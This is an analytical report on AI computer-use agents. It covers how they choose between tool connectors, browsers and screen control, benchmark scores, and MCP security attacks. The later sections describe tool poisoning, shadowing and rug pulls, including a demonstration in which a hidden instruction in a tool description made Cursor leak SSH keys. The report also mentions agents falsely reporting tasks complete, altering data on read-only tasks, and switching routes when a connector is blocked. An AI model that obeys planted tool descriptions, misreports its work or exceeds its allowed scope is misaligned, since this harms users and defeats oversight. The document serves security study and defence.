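The safeguard against deleting files may depend on the route Claude takes. When Claude uses Cowork's file tools, the user has to press "Allow" before it can permanently delete anything. When it controls the screen, deletion is listed among the things it has learned to avoid. Anthropic says that Claude always asks before permanently deleting files, but doesn't explain how software would recognise a click on "Empty Trash" as a deletion, so the prompt may be less dependable when Claude controls the screen.

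Software doesn't always prevent actions labeled "prohibited". The Anthropic permissions guide lists carrying out instructions from emails or web content as a prohibited action in Claude in Chrome. Ordinary code can block a web address, but it can't determine whether the model clicked a button because of the user's wishes or because of instructions on a web page. The prohibition therefore has to rely on training and classifiers, which can fail.

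### When a connector is missing or fails

These differences suggest a risk that Anthropic's documentation does not state explicitly. If a connector is missing or stops working, the task may move to a route that gives Claude broader access and makes its actions harder to read. A user who had approved a single tool for listing invoices might then be approving access to a whole website or program.

Anthropic's published rule is that Claude moves on to the next route when no connector exists. In its Cowork guides, Anthropic does not specify which route Claude tries next when a connector exists but fails, or when an administrator has blocked the connector's tool. It also reports no case there of either situation leading to screen control.

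The closest documented behaviour concerns the two browsers. If the user's preferred browser is unavailable, Claude tells her and continues with the other one. Anthropic says Claude asks first only if she requested a particular browser by name. Someone who chose the built-in browser to keep Claude away from her accounts could therefore end up with Claude working in Chrome, where she is signed in. Anthropic also says that when an action is blocked in "Automatically approve" mode, Claude looks for a safer way to finish the task or asks the user. It does not say whether the safer way may use a different route.

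The risk is limited because screen control is off until the user enables it and each new application brings a prompt, so she has a chance to notice the change. Screen control is also unavailable on the Team and Enterprise plans, where administrators set limits on connectors for everyone. The browser is available on those plans unless an administrator turns it off, so an administrator who blocks the mail connector from sending messages should also consider whether Claude can open the mail service's website.

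### Leaving the choice to the model

A developer can also give the model several routes at once and let it pick. *Hybrid Computer Use* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface that offers code and shell commands, the accessibility tree, and screenshots with mouse and keyboard. The model chooses a route at every step without a separate planner, using written instructions that explain what each route is good for. It can use one route to look and another to act, for example by taking a screenshot to read a form and then pressing a button through the accessibility tree.

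Switching routes can also leave the model with outdated coordinates. If it takes a screenshot and then opens a dialog through the accessibility tree, the dialog may cover the spot where it intended to click. Wang and colleagues add two guards that compare the model's information with the live desktop immediately before each input:

- For an action on the accessibility tree, the guard looks up the element again. If the element is missing, ambiguous or replaced, the guard rejects the action and doesn't substitute another element with a similar name.
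- For a click at coordinates, the guard compares the size of the desktop, the visible windows, their stacking order and the active window with those in the last screenshot. If the layout has changed, it blocks the click and returns a new screenshot.

The guards check whether the model's picture of the screen is out of date, not whether the user permits the action, so a click that approves a fraudulent invoice passes if the button is where the model last saw it. The second guard may also miss changes inside a window, such as an invoice list moving down a row, because the windows stay the same.

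OSWorld 2.0 is a benchmark of long desktop tasks that gives partial credit for unfinished work. With GPT-6 Astra, the system averaged 72.37 percent of the available credit, against 68.82 percent for CUA Driver, an open-source interface that also offers all three routes. With Claude Opus 5, the system completed 35.19 percent of the tasks in full, compared with 31.43 percent in the benchmark's official result for that model, and cost about 20 percent less.

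Wang and colleagues counted each model's calls to the accessibility tree and to the screenshot and mouse tools on OSWorld 1.0, an older version of the benchmark. GPT-5.4 made 80 percent of these calls through the accessibility tree, while Claude Opus 5.5 made 94 percent through screenshots and mouse input. The models ran in different hosts and at different reasoning settings, which may account for part of the gap. Still, a company that changes its model could end up with much less informative logs without changing any permissions.

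Removing the accessibility tree lowered GPT-5.4's score from 65.59 to 62.79 percent. For that model, at least, the more legible route, without screenshots or the mouse, scored about the same as the full setup but took 12 percent more steps.

### Programs that combine several routes

*OpenGCUA* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) goes further and lets the model write a short program at each step. The program can mix mouse clicks, operations on the accessibility tree, shell commands and requests to online services. It can also contain loops and conditions, so an early result can determine what happens next without running the model again. In one recorded task, the program copied an email draft from the screen, compared it with a saved version, and pressed "Send" only because the two matched.

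Zhou and colleagues note that OpenAI's developer guide now recommends a similar approach. Since the release of GPT-6 Astra, the guide has advised having models write and run short programs rather than rely mainly on the earlier mouse-and-keyboard tool.

Zhou and colleagues compare designs by who decides what to observe, how to act and how to organise the work. In their notation, the model starts from its working notes *m* and the latest observation *o*. It then updates its notes and chooses which views to request next, *q* (a screenshot, an accessibility tree, both or neither), and which program to run, *p*. Simpler agents have some of these choices fixed in advance. For a screen-only agent, for instance, *q* is always a screenshot and *p* is always one mouse or keyboard action.

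| Design | What the agent observes | How it acts | Who chooses the route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen agent | Screenshots | One mouse or keyboard action at a time | No choice |
| Command-line agent | Output of commands | Shell commands and scripts | No choice |
| Multi-agent hybrid | Fixed for each subagent | Fixed for each subagent | An orchestrator, for each subtask |
| Screen and shell agent | A screenshot after every step, plus command output | A list of clicks and commands | The model, for each action |
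| Generalist agent | Views the model requests, plus program output | A program that can use every route | The model, at each step |

Cowork's model has many routes available, as a generalist agent does, but Anthropic has given it a preferred order, so Cowork does not fit neatly into any row.

Zhou and colleagues compared their full system with screen control alone on the 82 OSWorld 2.0 tasks that need no internet access. Across eight models, the full system raised the average score from 45.3 to 64.9 percent and reduced the number of steps by 53 percent. Much of the improvement came from adding the shell. GLM-5.3-Flash scored 29.6 percent with screen control alone, 55.8 percent with the screen and shell commands, 63.2 percent when it could also write programs, and 64.9 percent with the full system. Since the tasks exclude live online services, they don't test how well the models choose between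 a website and its connector.

When a model acts by writing programs, users need different information from a permission prompt. For example, the model might write a program that goes through all open invoices and presses "Approve" on each one below 2,000 euros. A reader can see the limit in the code, but not in a list of click coordinates. Even so, nobody knows which invoices the program will approve until it runs. OpenGCUA asks the model to state each program's purpose in plain language, which the host can show the user. In one task, one statement summarised 64 lines of code that changed the status of 29 sales leads. These statements help users understand what an honest model is doing, but a model that has accepted a planted instruction could describe its program wrongly.

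The version of OpenGCUA for users' own computers also specifies what the agent does when a method fails, which Anthropic's guides don't specify for connectors. To avoid disturbing someone who is using the same computer, the agent prefers actions on the accessibility tree, then clicks aimed at a particular window, and finally input that takes over the screen. It can move to a more intrusive method if a less intrusive one is unavailable or doesn't work, but it has to coordinate with the user before taking over the screen. It can also ask the user to authorise a consequential action, but only if the model recognises that the action is consequential.

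### Orchestrators and subagents

In a multi-agent system, an orchestrator splits the task among subagents, each with a fixed set of routes. Wang and colleagues cite CoAct-1, in which one subagent writes code and another operates the screen. They also compare their results with StateAct, which works directly on program data where it can and hands visual work to a screen subagent. StateAct scored 61.6 percent on an earlier release of OSWorld 2.0 at about $7.80 per task, compared with roughly $10 for Hybrid Computer Use with GPT-6 Astra. The two systems used different models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the orchestrator.

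This design's security advantage is that the route changes at a handover, where a host could check permissions. The host could also give the screen subagent access to fewer applications than the other subagents. The fixed routes also limit what a misled subagent can do, though less than they appear to. A subagent that only has the screen cannot call the shell directly, but it could open a terminal window and type a command, unless the host restricts typing there, as Claude Code does.

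## How well agents choose between tools and the screen in benchmarks

Claude Cowork has a preferred order (connector, then browser, then screen), but many agents leave the choice to the model. Benchmarks can test that choice by giving an agent several ways to do a task and checking whether it finishes. Five research groups have built or run such tests since 2025, and their results differ on whether adding tools helps.

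### How OSWorld-MCP tests hybrid agents

The original OSWorld benchmark has 369 tasks in real desktop programs, such as copying a spreadsheet column to a new sheet. Agents normally attempt them using only the mouse and keyboard. *OSWorld-MCP* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) adds tools, so the agent can choose between a tool call and a screen action at every step. In one example, installing an extension in the code editor VS Code takes at least four screen actions but only one tool call.

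The researchers had OpenAI's o3 model write code for every task, turned the 72 working solutions into tools, and added 192 tools from existing MCP servers. At least two reviewers inspected each tool and removed duplicates and tools that fit only one task. This left 158 tools for seven applications, including 25 distractors. The host normally shows the agent only the tools for the application it is using.

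The reviewers also sorted the tasks, leaving out eight that need Google Drive. They labelled 250 tasks "tool-beneficial", because at least one tool makes the work substantially more efficient, and the other 111 "non-tool-beneficial". The benchmark has three scores:

- Accuracy is the share of tasks the agent completes.
- Average completion steps is the mean number of steps per task.
- Tool invocation rate (TIR) is the share of all tasks that the agent completes by the labelled route.

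The formula for the last score is:

```text
TIR = (n_t + n_g) / (N_t + N_g)

N_t = number of tool-beneficial tasks
n_t = those the agent completed with at least one tool call
N_g = number of non-tool-beneficial tasks
n_g = those the agent completed without any tool call
```

Suppose approving invoice 4471 is a tool-beneficial task. An agent that approves it by clicking the button raises its accuracy but not its TIR. If the agent instead calls `approve_invoice` with the wrong invoice number, neither score rises.

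The name "tool invocation rate" (TIR) is misleading, because a failed task never counts towards it. Claude Sonnet 4, the best single model in the original tests, had a TIR of 36.3 percent, which Jia and colleagues call low. But it completed only 43.3 percent of the tasks, which was the highest TIR it could have had. It took the labelled route in about 84 percent of the tasks it completed, so most of the shortfall came from failed tasks rather than from taking the wrong route.

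An earlier testbed, *MCPWorld* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), has 201 tasks in ten open-source applications and supports agents that use the screen, tools or both. Because the researchers have the source code, they can place checks inside each application. For example, they can detect when a program stops at a breakpoint, which a later screenshot or saved file might not show. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 75.12 percent of the tasks, but this figure isn't comparable with OSWorld-MCP scores because the tasks are different.

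### Scores on OSWorld-MCP

In the original tests, tools raised every model's accuracy, though by very different amounts. With a limit of 15 steps, o3 rose from 8.3 to 20.4 percent. With a limit of 50, Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 40.1 to 43.3 percent. Qwen2.5-VL gained less than one point at 50 steps and needed about seven more steps per task with tools.

Tasks that call for several tools remained hard. Claude Sonnet 4 completed none of the tasks that need four rounds of tool calls with the screen alone, and 16.7 percent with tools. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 20.5 to 15.5 percent when Jia and colleagues showed it all 158 tools instead of only the relevant ones.

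*ToolCUA* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) reports scores for newer models on the 333 tasks left after excluding impossible ones. Each score is the average of three runs with a limit of 50 steps.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | TIR (%) | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.35 | 40.24 | 19.07 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B | 48.05 | 41.14 | 24.19 |
| ToolCUA-8B | 46.85 | 24.32 | 14.93 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 43.84 | 36.04 | 21.19 |
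| Claude Sonnet 4 | 43.54 | 35.74 | 19.76 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41.14 | 34.23 | 25.40 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 40.84 | 11.71 | 21.86 |

The comparison leaves out GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, so it doesn't show what the best current agents can do. Models with similar accuracy can complete tasks in quite different ways. Qwen3.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed almost the same share of tasks, but Qwen3.5 hardly ever completed a tool-beneficial task with a tool. COBRA, a defence discussed later, also has scores on this benchmark.

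### Whether adding tools helps

Hu and colleagues also compared models with and without tools, and found that five existing models did worse with them.

| Model | Screen only (%) | Screen and tools (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.9 | 48.4 | −13.5 |
| EvoCUA-32B | 52.6 | 40.5 | −12.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 47.7 | 43.5 | −4.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 41.1 | 38.1 | −3.0 |
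| Qwen3-VL-8B | 29.0 | 28.2 | −0.8 |
| ToolCUA-8B | 42.9 | 46.8 | +3.9 |

Agents can choose badly by using tools too little or too much. Qwen3-VL-8B almost never called a tool, even when one would have shortened the task. Claude Sonnet 4 called tools often, making an average of 2.9 calls even in tasks it completed where no tool was useful. A model may call a tool before it has the necessary context, or give up on the screen too early.

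The largest losses in the table are also the least certain. For the two Claude models and EvoCUA, Hu and colleagues ran only the tests with tools themselves. They took the screen-only scores from runs that the OSWorld project had published, which may have used different prompts and software. The screen-only score can determine whether tools appear to help. With tools, Claude Sonnet 4's score rises from 40.1 to 43.3 percent in one paper but falls from 47.7 to 43.5 percent in the other. The task sets differ slightly too, but the difference in screen-only scores explains most of the disagreement.

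Hu and colleagues ran both tests themselves for the two Qwen models, and the losses were at most 3.0 points. The evidence better supports their more modest claim, that adding tools isn't enough to make agents choose well between tools and the screen, than the idea that tools seriously harm performance.

### Training a model to switch routes

Hu and colleagues trained ToolCUA, a small model, to choose between tools and the screen. They had few recordings of agents switching between the two, so they started with 10,000 recordings of agents using only the screen. They used a language model to generate tools that could have replaced parts of each recording, such as one that opens a browser's language settings, and then rewrote the recordings as mixtures of tool calls and screen actions. Where they kept the screen actions, they removed the matching tool from the list of available tools, which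 taught the model to use the screen when a tool was missing.

The model first learned to imitate these mixed recordings and then practised the individual steps at which an agent switches routes. In the last stage it attempted whole tasks on working desktops through reinforcement learning, a method that strengthens the behaviour that earns a higher reward. The reward for one attempt is:

```text
R = R_format + R_accuracy + 0.4 × R_tool + 0.2 × R_length
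```

The first two terms reward a correctly formatted answer and a completed task. The other two count only if the attempt succeeds.

`R_tool` is 1 if the agent called at least one tool on a task labelled tool-beneficial, or called none on a task where tools are unnecessary. Otherwise it is 0. The researchers produced the labels by running a stronger model on each training task with and without tools and comparing its success rates. Human annotators then checked whether the tools helped.

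`R_length` compares an attempt's number of steps, *s*, with the average, *a*, for a group of attempts at the same task. If *s* is below *a*, the term is 1 + (*a* − *s*)/*a*. Otherwise it is exp(−(*s* − *a*)/(30 − *a*)), where 30 is the maximum number of steps. With an average of 15, a successful attempt of 10 steps gets 1.33 and one of 20 steps gets 0.72. After weighting, the shorter attempt gets about 0.12 more, compared with 0.4 for choosing the labelled route.

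The tool term is crude because it applies to the whole task. An agent that called `list_invoices` once and then clicked through everything else would receive the full tool term, although its extra steps would reduce the length term.

ToolCUA completed 46.85 percent of the tasks, compared with 28.23 percent for the model it started from. Much of this gain came from training in general, since the same starting model reached 42.05 percent when Hu and colleagues trained it on screen actions alone. The tool and length terms in the reward also contributed, since removing them left the model about seven points behind after 20 training steps. On 107 Windows tasks, access to tools raised the trained model's score from 37.7 to 40.5 percent but lowered the starting model's by about a point.

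The model still relies mainly on the screen. It completed 45.80 percent of the tool-beneficial tasks but used a tool in only about a third of those successes, so its better score is weak evidence that it has learned when to use a tool.

For security, the missing tools in the training data matter more. The model learned to use the screen when a tool was unavailable, and the reward didn't depend on why it was unavailable. If an administrator blocks `approve_invoice` and the host leaves it off the list, the model sees the same list as it would if nobody had built the tool. A model trained this way could try the "Approve" button in both cases.

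### The same tools with two models

In *Screenshots or Tools?*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of mismatched starting scores by using the same software, prompt and tools throughout. They compared the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-8B, which writes out its thinking before it acts, with a version that doesn't, on 309 OSWorld-MCP tasks with five runs in each condition.

| Measure | Reasoning version | Non-reasoning version |
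|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the screen only | 30.5% | 25.4% |
| Accuracy with the screen and tools | 34.5% | 19.5% |
| Tasks with at least one tool call | 17.8% | 10.4% |
| Tasks the agent wrongly reported as complete | 21.7% | 33.0% |

Tools raised the reasoning version's accuracy by 4.0 points and lowered the non-reasoning version's by 5.9. The non-reasoning version ignored the spreadsheet tools, sometimes called tools that didn't exist, and more often stopped early, treating unfinished tasks as complete. Fan and colleagues don't claim that reasoning caused the difference, because the two versions also differ in other ways. The large Qwen3-VL model in Hu and colleagues' tests was also a reasoning model, and it lost three points.

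Tool calls can't explain the whole effect either. In four applications, including the VLC media player and the image editor GIMP, neither version called any tools, yet their accuracy still changed. Weighted by the number of tasks, these four applications account for about 1.8 of the 4.0 points gained and 3.0 of the 5.9 points lost. Fan and colleagues attribute these changes to chance and the different prompt. If the prompt is responsible, a list of tools can change how an agent uses the screen even when the agent never calls one.

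At least one tool could have helped with 230 of the tasks, but even the reasoning version of the agent called a tool in only 23.9 percent of those tasks. In VLC, tools could have helped with 16 of the 17 tasks.

Fan and colleagues then tried to increase tool use through reinforcement learning. The basic reward was +1 for success and −1 for failure, with small penalties for long attempts. They added a bonus for each new tool call that ran without an error and did more than read data. On spreadsheet tasks, tool use rose from 0.03 to 0.33, but accuracy on tasks outside the training set didn't improve.

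The reason was that the agent didn't know how to use the tools, so it could fail even when it was right to choose them. Between 98 and 100 percent of its tool calls ran, but none of 23 find-and-replace calls and none of 16 format conversions had the intended effect. The server reported success even when a search matched nothing. Similarly, adding documentation for the tools to the prompt tripled the calls to the tools it described but didn't improve accuracy.

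### When an agent can do without screenshots

A screenshot takes up about 2,000 tokens, the units in which models process text and images and providers charge for them. Fan and colleagues tested two ways of saving tokens. One was to keep only the last two screenshots in the model's input instead of the last four. The other was to leave out the screenshot that follows a successful tool call, because the result is already there as text.

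Applying both restrictions to the reasoning version without further training cut input by about a third, from 337,100 to 219,500 tokens per task, and lowered accuracy by 3.9 points. After training under the same restrictions, the agent completed 37.8 percent of the tasks with 53 percent of the original input. Before that training, and with all its screenshots, it completed 33.0 percent.

Most of that improvement came from the 74 tasks used in training. On the other 235, the retrained agent did about as well as the original. Matched training therefore roughly halved the number of input tokens without making the agent measurably better or worse at new tasks. Fan and colleagues also trained an agent that kept all its screenshots, which reached 41.0 percent but used about 1.6 times as many tokens in total.

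Leaving out screenshots also removes evidence. If a find-and-replace call changes nothing but the server reports success, the next screenshot could reveal the mistake, but the rule drops that screenshot because the call appeared to work. A host could keep the evidence for auditors by storing every screenshot while sending fewer to the model.

### A hybrid agent that preferred the browser

Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, studied business software instead of desktop programs. Their 729 tasks cover ServiceNow, which companies use to manage IT support, GitLab, which programmers use to share code, and ERPNext, which handles orders and accounts. They gave the same models different routes:

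- A tool agent used existing MCP servers with between 7 and 83 tools.
- A browser agent used Playwright, which offers both accessibility trees and screenshots.
- A terminal agent wrote shell commands, nearly all of them HTTP requests to the service's programming interface (API).
- A hybrid agent had both the terminal and the browser.
- A fifth agent had one general tool that could send any request to the API.

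| Agent | Claude Sonnet 4.6: success, cost per task | Claude Opus 4.6: success, cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| MCP tools | 32.9%, $0.51 | 39.2%, $0.58 |
| Browser | 72.2%, $3.29 | 79.9%, $3.97 |
| Terminal | 72.7%, $0.56 | 78.7%, $1.22 |
| Terminal and browser | 72.0%, $1.94 | 81.4%, $2.22 |
| One general API tool | 73.5%, $0.15 | 79.2%, $0.25 |

The MCP agent did badly mainly because its tools were too narrow. No suitable tool existed for 210 of the 330 ServiceNow tasks. Where one existed, it often exposed only some of the fields the task required. A single general tool solved most of the problem, so the result reflects a weakness in these servers rather than in MCP.

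But a general tool is harder to supervise, because the host has to interpret an HTTP request instead of reading a tool's name. Narrow tools don't always limit what an agent can do, either. On 12 ServiceNow tasks, the MCP agent found no tool for the data it needed, so it used a script-creation tool to run its own code on the server. Those scripts were harder to audit than a direct request for the data would have been.

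On ServiceNow with Sonnet 4.6, the terminal agent solved 55 tasks that the browser agent failed, and the browser agent solved 51 that the terminal agent failed. Picking the right agent for every task would have solved 89.1 percent of tasks. The hybrid agent solved 72.1 percent, slightly less than either agent alone. With Opus 4.6, it solved 83.0 percent, the best result on ServiceNow.

The hybrid agent had instructions in its prompt to prefer the terminal for data operations, but with Sonnet 4.6 it still made 82 percent of its ServiceNow calls through the browser. It used the terminal almost only for creating records and the browser for nearly everything else. To filter a list, it often made 30 to 50 browser calls and frequently ran out of turns, although the terminal agent could do the same job with a few requests.

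The 82 percent is a share of calls, not tasks, which makes the preference look stronger than it was. If an agent did one task with 40 browser calls and another with five terminal commands, 89 percent of its calls would go to the browser even though it split the tasks evenly. Some tasks also suited the browser better, and the prompt didn't forbid using it.

One group of ten ServiceNow tasks required "impersonation", a function that lets an administrator act as another user, and only the browser worked. Across the four models tested, the browser agent succeeded in 95 percent of attempts, while the terminal and MCP agents never did. The terminal agent received a reply that seemed to confirm the change of user, but the change depends on the browser session and never took effect. The hybrid agent succeeded through the user menu.

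Impersonation lets an agent act with another user's rights, so it is one of the operations a company would most want to control. An agent with a browser and an administrator's login can do it even without a matching tool, as with the restore function in BookStack.

Bechard and colleagues also describe a case outside the benchmark in which a user builds an automated workflow in a drag-and-drop editor. ServiceNow's public API doesn't offer this function, so the terminal agent can't do it reliably. For most other work, they recommend starting with the API and using the browser only for the kinds of task that need it.

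### Value, cost and harm

A small example shows why a short route can be more reliable. Suppose that approving an invoice takes 20 actions on the screen and each succeeds 98 percent of the time. If one mistake ruins the task and the mistakes are independent, the agent succeeds with probability 0.98^20, or about 67 percent. A single tool call that works 90 percent of the time is the better choice. (These numbers are illustrative and don't come from any of the studies.)

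The tool's advantage depends on how many actions the screen route takes. A five-action route would succeed about 90 percent of the time, the same as the tool. Real agents can also notice and correct mistakes. If this agent corrected half of its errors, each action would effectively be 99 percent reliable, and all 20 would succeed about 82 percent of the time.

Reliability is only one part of a good choice. For each route *r*, an agent or its host could estimate:

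```text
U(r) = p(r) × V − C(r) − H(r)

p(r) = probability of completing the task by this route
V    = value of the completed task
C(r) = cost of the route in money and time
H(r) = expected harm: the probability of each possible harm
       times the damage it would do, added together
```

Suppose completing the approval is worth 10 euros to the user. The tool call costs 0.05 euros and the screen route 0.60. Without the harm term, the tool is worth 8.95 euros and the screen about 6.10. Now suppose the tool comes from an unknown developer and has a 1 percent chance of causing the loss of the full 1,250 euros. Its expected harm is 12.50 euros, which lowers its value to −3.55. If the screen route has a 0.1 percent chance of causing the same loss, it is still worth about 4.85 euros, so it is now the better choice even though it is less reliable.

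None of the scores or training rewards in these studies contains a term for harm.

| Study | Value | Cost | Choice of route | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | Accuracy | Steps | TIR | None |
| Hu and colleagues | Success and correct format | Steps compared with other attempts | Bonus for the labelled route | None |
| Fan and colleagues | Success | Small penalties for long attempts | Bonus for tool calls in one experiment | None |
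| Bechard and colleagues | Success | Dollars per task | None | None in the score |

A benchmark captures some harm indirectly, because an agent that ruins its task usually fails it, but it can miss harm when the agent still completes the task. Bechard and colleagues audited the changes their agents requested and found a task in which the terminal agent had created two problem records instead of one. The test counted this as a success because it checked only that a matching record existed.

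In tasks that asked only for information, the terminal agent tried to change something in 9 of 465 cases, and the MCP agent in 2 of 466. One task asked for an access token for a news feed, and three of the four models tried to replace the token instead of reading it. These attempts were rare, but the tasks were short and each ran on a single platform. The researchers couldn't count unwanted changes by the browser agent, because its record doesn't distinguish a click that submits a form from one that opens a menu.

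Hu and colleagues recommend user consent, permission limits and human confirmation for deployed agents, but their reward includes none of these. If asking for confirmation counted as a step, the reward's length term would slightly discourage it.

### What instructions can do

In the ServiceNow result, Sonnet 4.6 filtered lists in the browser even though its instructions were to prefer the terminal for data operations. Written instructions don't guarantee that an agent will use the preferred tool, so a company that needs its agents to stay out of the browser has to remove the browser or block the action in software.

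Instructions may still influence an agent's choices despite this result. Bechard and colleagues analysed the hybrid agent's choices for only one model on one platform, and report no comparison with a prompt that lacked the preference. Without it, the agent might have used the browser even more. In Fan and colleagues' experiment, the tool documentation did change which tools the agent called. A stronger model might also follow the preference more closely, although Opus 4.6's better score on ServiceNow doesn't establish that it did.

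A company also can't use these studies to predict how an agent would choose under attack, because their tasks measure ordinary performance. Bechard and colleagues state that they ran no adversarial tasks. An agent that ignored a preference by accident might or might not obey a planted instruction to change routes. A high TIR doesn't imply a low attack success rate either, since an agent can take the labelled route with a tool that an attacker controls.

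## Poisoned tool descriptions and altered screens

Whether an agent calls a tool or controls the screen, it relies on information it can't verify, and attackers can exploit this. Before a tool call, the model has only the supplier's description of the tool, while before a click it has only a view of the screen from a few seconds ago, and much of the text on that screen may come from strangers.

### Why a description can act before anyone calls the tool

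The tool descriptions that the host puts into the model's input stay there while the model works, even those for tools it never calls.

Suppose the user with invoice 4471 has also connected a free currency converter from a developer she doesn't know. The converter's description contains a made-up rule about which bank account to use for payments. When she asks the agent to pay the printing firm, the model may apply the rule and put the wrong account number into a call to the accounting server. The converter never runs, so blocking calls to it would not have helped, and the log shows only a call to a trusted server with a valid token.

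Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (1 April 2025) brought this kind of attack, called tool poisoning, to public attention. The company demonstrated it on Cursor, a popular programming agent, using a malicious server with a tool for adding two numbers. The tool's description included a hidden instruction to read private files and pass their contents as an extra argument. Cursor sent the server the user's SSH keys, which give access to other computers, and a settings file that typically holds passwords for other MCP servers.

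Cursor asked for permission before the call, but its dialog showed a shortened version of the request, and even the extended view left out the stolen key. The user could not see the instruction or the data leaving her machine, so the permission request did not protect her.

In a second demonstration, Invariant Labs connected Cursor to a trusted server for sending email and to a malicious one. The malicious server's description contained a false rule about the email tool. Cursor then sent every email to the attacker, even when the user had named another recipient. Invariant Labs calls this shadowing. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster et al., 2026) uses the same word for a tool that impersonates an approved one, such as a second `approve_invoice` from a different server.

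A tool that impersonates an approved one and a false argument sent to the real tool need different defences. A host can catch an impersonator by recording which server each approved tool belongs to. That check misses a false recipient sent to the real email tool, because the call still goes to the right server. To catch that, the host has to compare the call's arguments with what the user asked for.

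A server can also offer harmless tools until the user has approved it and then change them, which Invariant Labs calls a rug pull. The company recommends that hosts pin each tool, which means recording a hash of the approved version and refusing to use the tool if the hash no longer matches. A hash of the description detects changes to the wording but not to the code behind it. If the server runs on the user's computer, the host can pin the program as well, but the operator of a remote server can replace its code without any client noticing.

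| Attack | What the attacker supplies | Missing check |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned description | A hidden instruction in a tool's description | The host doesn't show the user the full description and arguments |
| False rule about another tool | A description that changes how the model uses a trusted tool | The host doesn't compare the trusted tool's arguments with the user's request |
| Impersonation | A tool that looks like an approved one | The host doesn't check which server the tool belongs to |
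| Change after approval | New wording or new code | The host doesn't compare the tool with the approved version |

Invariant Labs builds security software for agents, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. Its demonstrations show that these attacks can work, but not how often they succeed.

### How often models obey poisoned descriptions

*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) measured this using 353 tools from 45 real MCP servers and 1,348 test cases. The researchers wrote the cases with the help of language models and checked each one by hand. Each case pairs a harmless request, such as creating a file, with one poisoned description. The researchers added the description to the server's real tool list, gave the model the request and recorded which tools it tried to call.

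An attack succeeded if the model used one of the server's legitimate tools to do what the attacker wanted. The poisoned tool never had to run. The cases fall into three types:

- The user's request matches the poisoned tool, but the description sends the model to a more powerful tool instead. These attacks succeeded 36.7 percent of the time.
- The user asks for something else, and the description adds an extra call, for example to read a private key before creating the file. These succeeded 26.7 percent of the time.
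- The user asks for something else, and the description changes an argument in the correct call, such as the recipient of an email. These succeeded 46.7 percent of the time.

(The paper's counts for the three types add up to 1,497 rather than 1,348.)

Changed arguments are also hard for a user to notice. The agent calls the tool the user expected, so a permission prompt that shows only the tool's name looks normal.

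The researchers tested 16 models, four of them both with and without reasoning, which makes 20 settings. The average attack success rate was 36.5 percent.

| Model | Without reasoning (%) | With reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | – | 72.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | – | 70.9 |
| Phi-4 | – | 70.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 61.8 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | – | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 23.7 | 58.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 56.5 | – |
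| Qwen3-235B | 17.2 | 50.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.0 | 41.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | – | 34.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 5.1 | 27.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24.6 | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14.9 | – |
| Gemma 2 9B | 14.5 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.1 | – |
| Mistral | 8.3 | – |

Wang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are often more vulnerable because they follow instructions better. The Qwen3 results partly support this. Reasoning raised the attack success rate by 22 to 35 points at every model size. The evidence that larger models are more vulnerable is weaker, since Qwen3-14B was less vulnerable than the 8B model and the 235B model was less vulnerable than the 32B one.

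A model can have a low attack success rate without recognising the attacks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused more often than any other model, but in less than 3 percent of cases. Most failures occurred because the model ignored the planted instruction. In another 18.9 percent of failures, the model called the poisoned tool itself. The researchers count this as a failed attack because the call is easier to notice. But the call still sends a request to a server that the attacker controls, so the success rate leaves out some dangerous behaviour.

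The wording of an attack also matters. The researchers tried two stock phrases meant to make the planted instructions more forceful, and each raised the success rate by less than three points on average. But with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one phrase cut the success rate for changed arguments from 47.7 to 6.4 percent, while the other raised it to 53.7 percent. An attacker could try several wordings and keep the one that works, so an average across wordings can make a model look safer than it is.

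Instructions that work in one place may also fail in another. InjecAgent, an older benchmark, plants instructions in the results that tools return. When Wang and colleagues moved those instructions into tool descriptions, the attacks succeeded at most 0.1 percent of the time against Qwen3-8B. They suggest this is probably because a tool result is the newest text in the model's input, whereas a description is one of many that the model read earlier. An agent that resists InjecAgent's instructions in a tool description may therefore still obey instructions written specifically for tool descriptions.

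MCPTox tests models rather than finished products. A host that showed the user each call's full arguments, or compared them with the user's request, could have stopped some of these calls. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures don't describe current ones.

### Attacks on complete products

Yang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *MCPSecBench*, tested products that people use. The February 2026 version of their benchmark runs 17 kinds of attack, 15 times each, against Claude Desktop with Claude Opus 4.5, OpenAI's platform with GPT-4.1, and Cursor 2.3.29 with its default settings. The researchers first define what a secure MCP system must guarantee, and then count any violation as a successful attack:

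- The client acts only on safe prompts, and its tool calls fit what the user wants.
- Every message arrives exactly as an authorised sender wrote it.
- The server runs only verified tools, and their results break no safety rule.
- The host authorises every operation that has side effects, and its settings are valid.

Tool poisoning involves more than one item on this list. The server supplies the false description, but the harm occurs when the client makes a call that doesn't fit the user's request.

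Attacks on each of the four parts succeeded against at least one product, and the core attacks on the protocol and the host succeeded against all three. Results differed most for prompt injection, which succeeded in 0 percent of runs against Claude Desktop and 100 percent against Cursor. The 0 percent result comes from only 15 runs, and an attack that works 18 percent of the time would still fail in all 15 in about one test out of 20. The products also differ in both model and software, so the comparison can't show which caused the difference.

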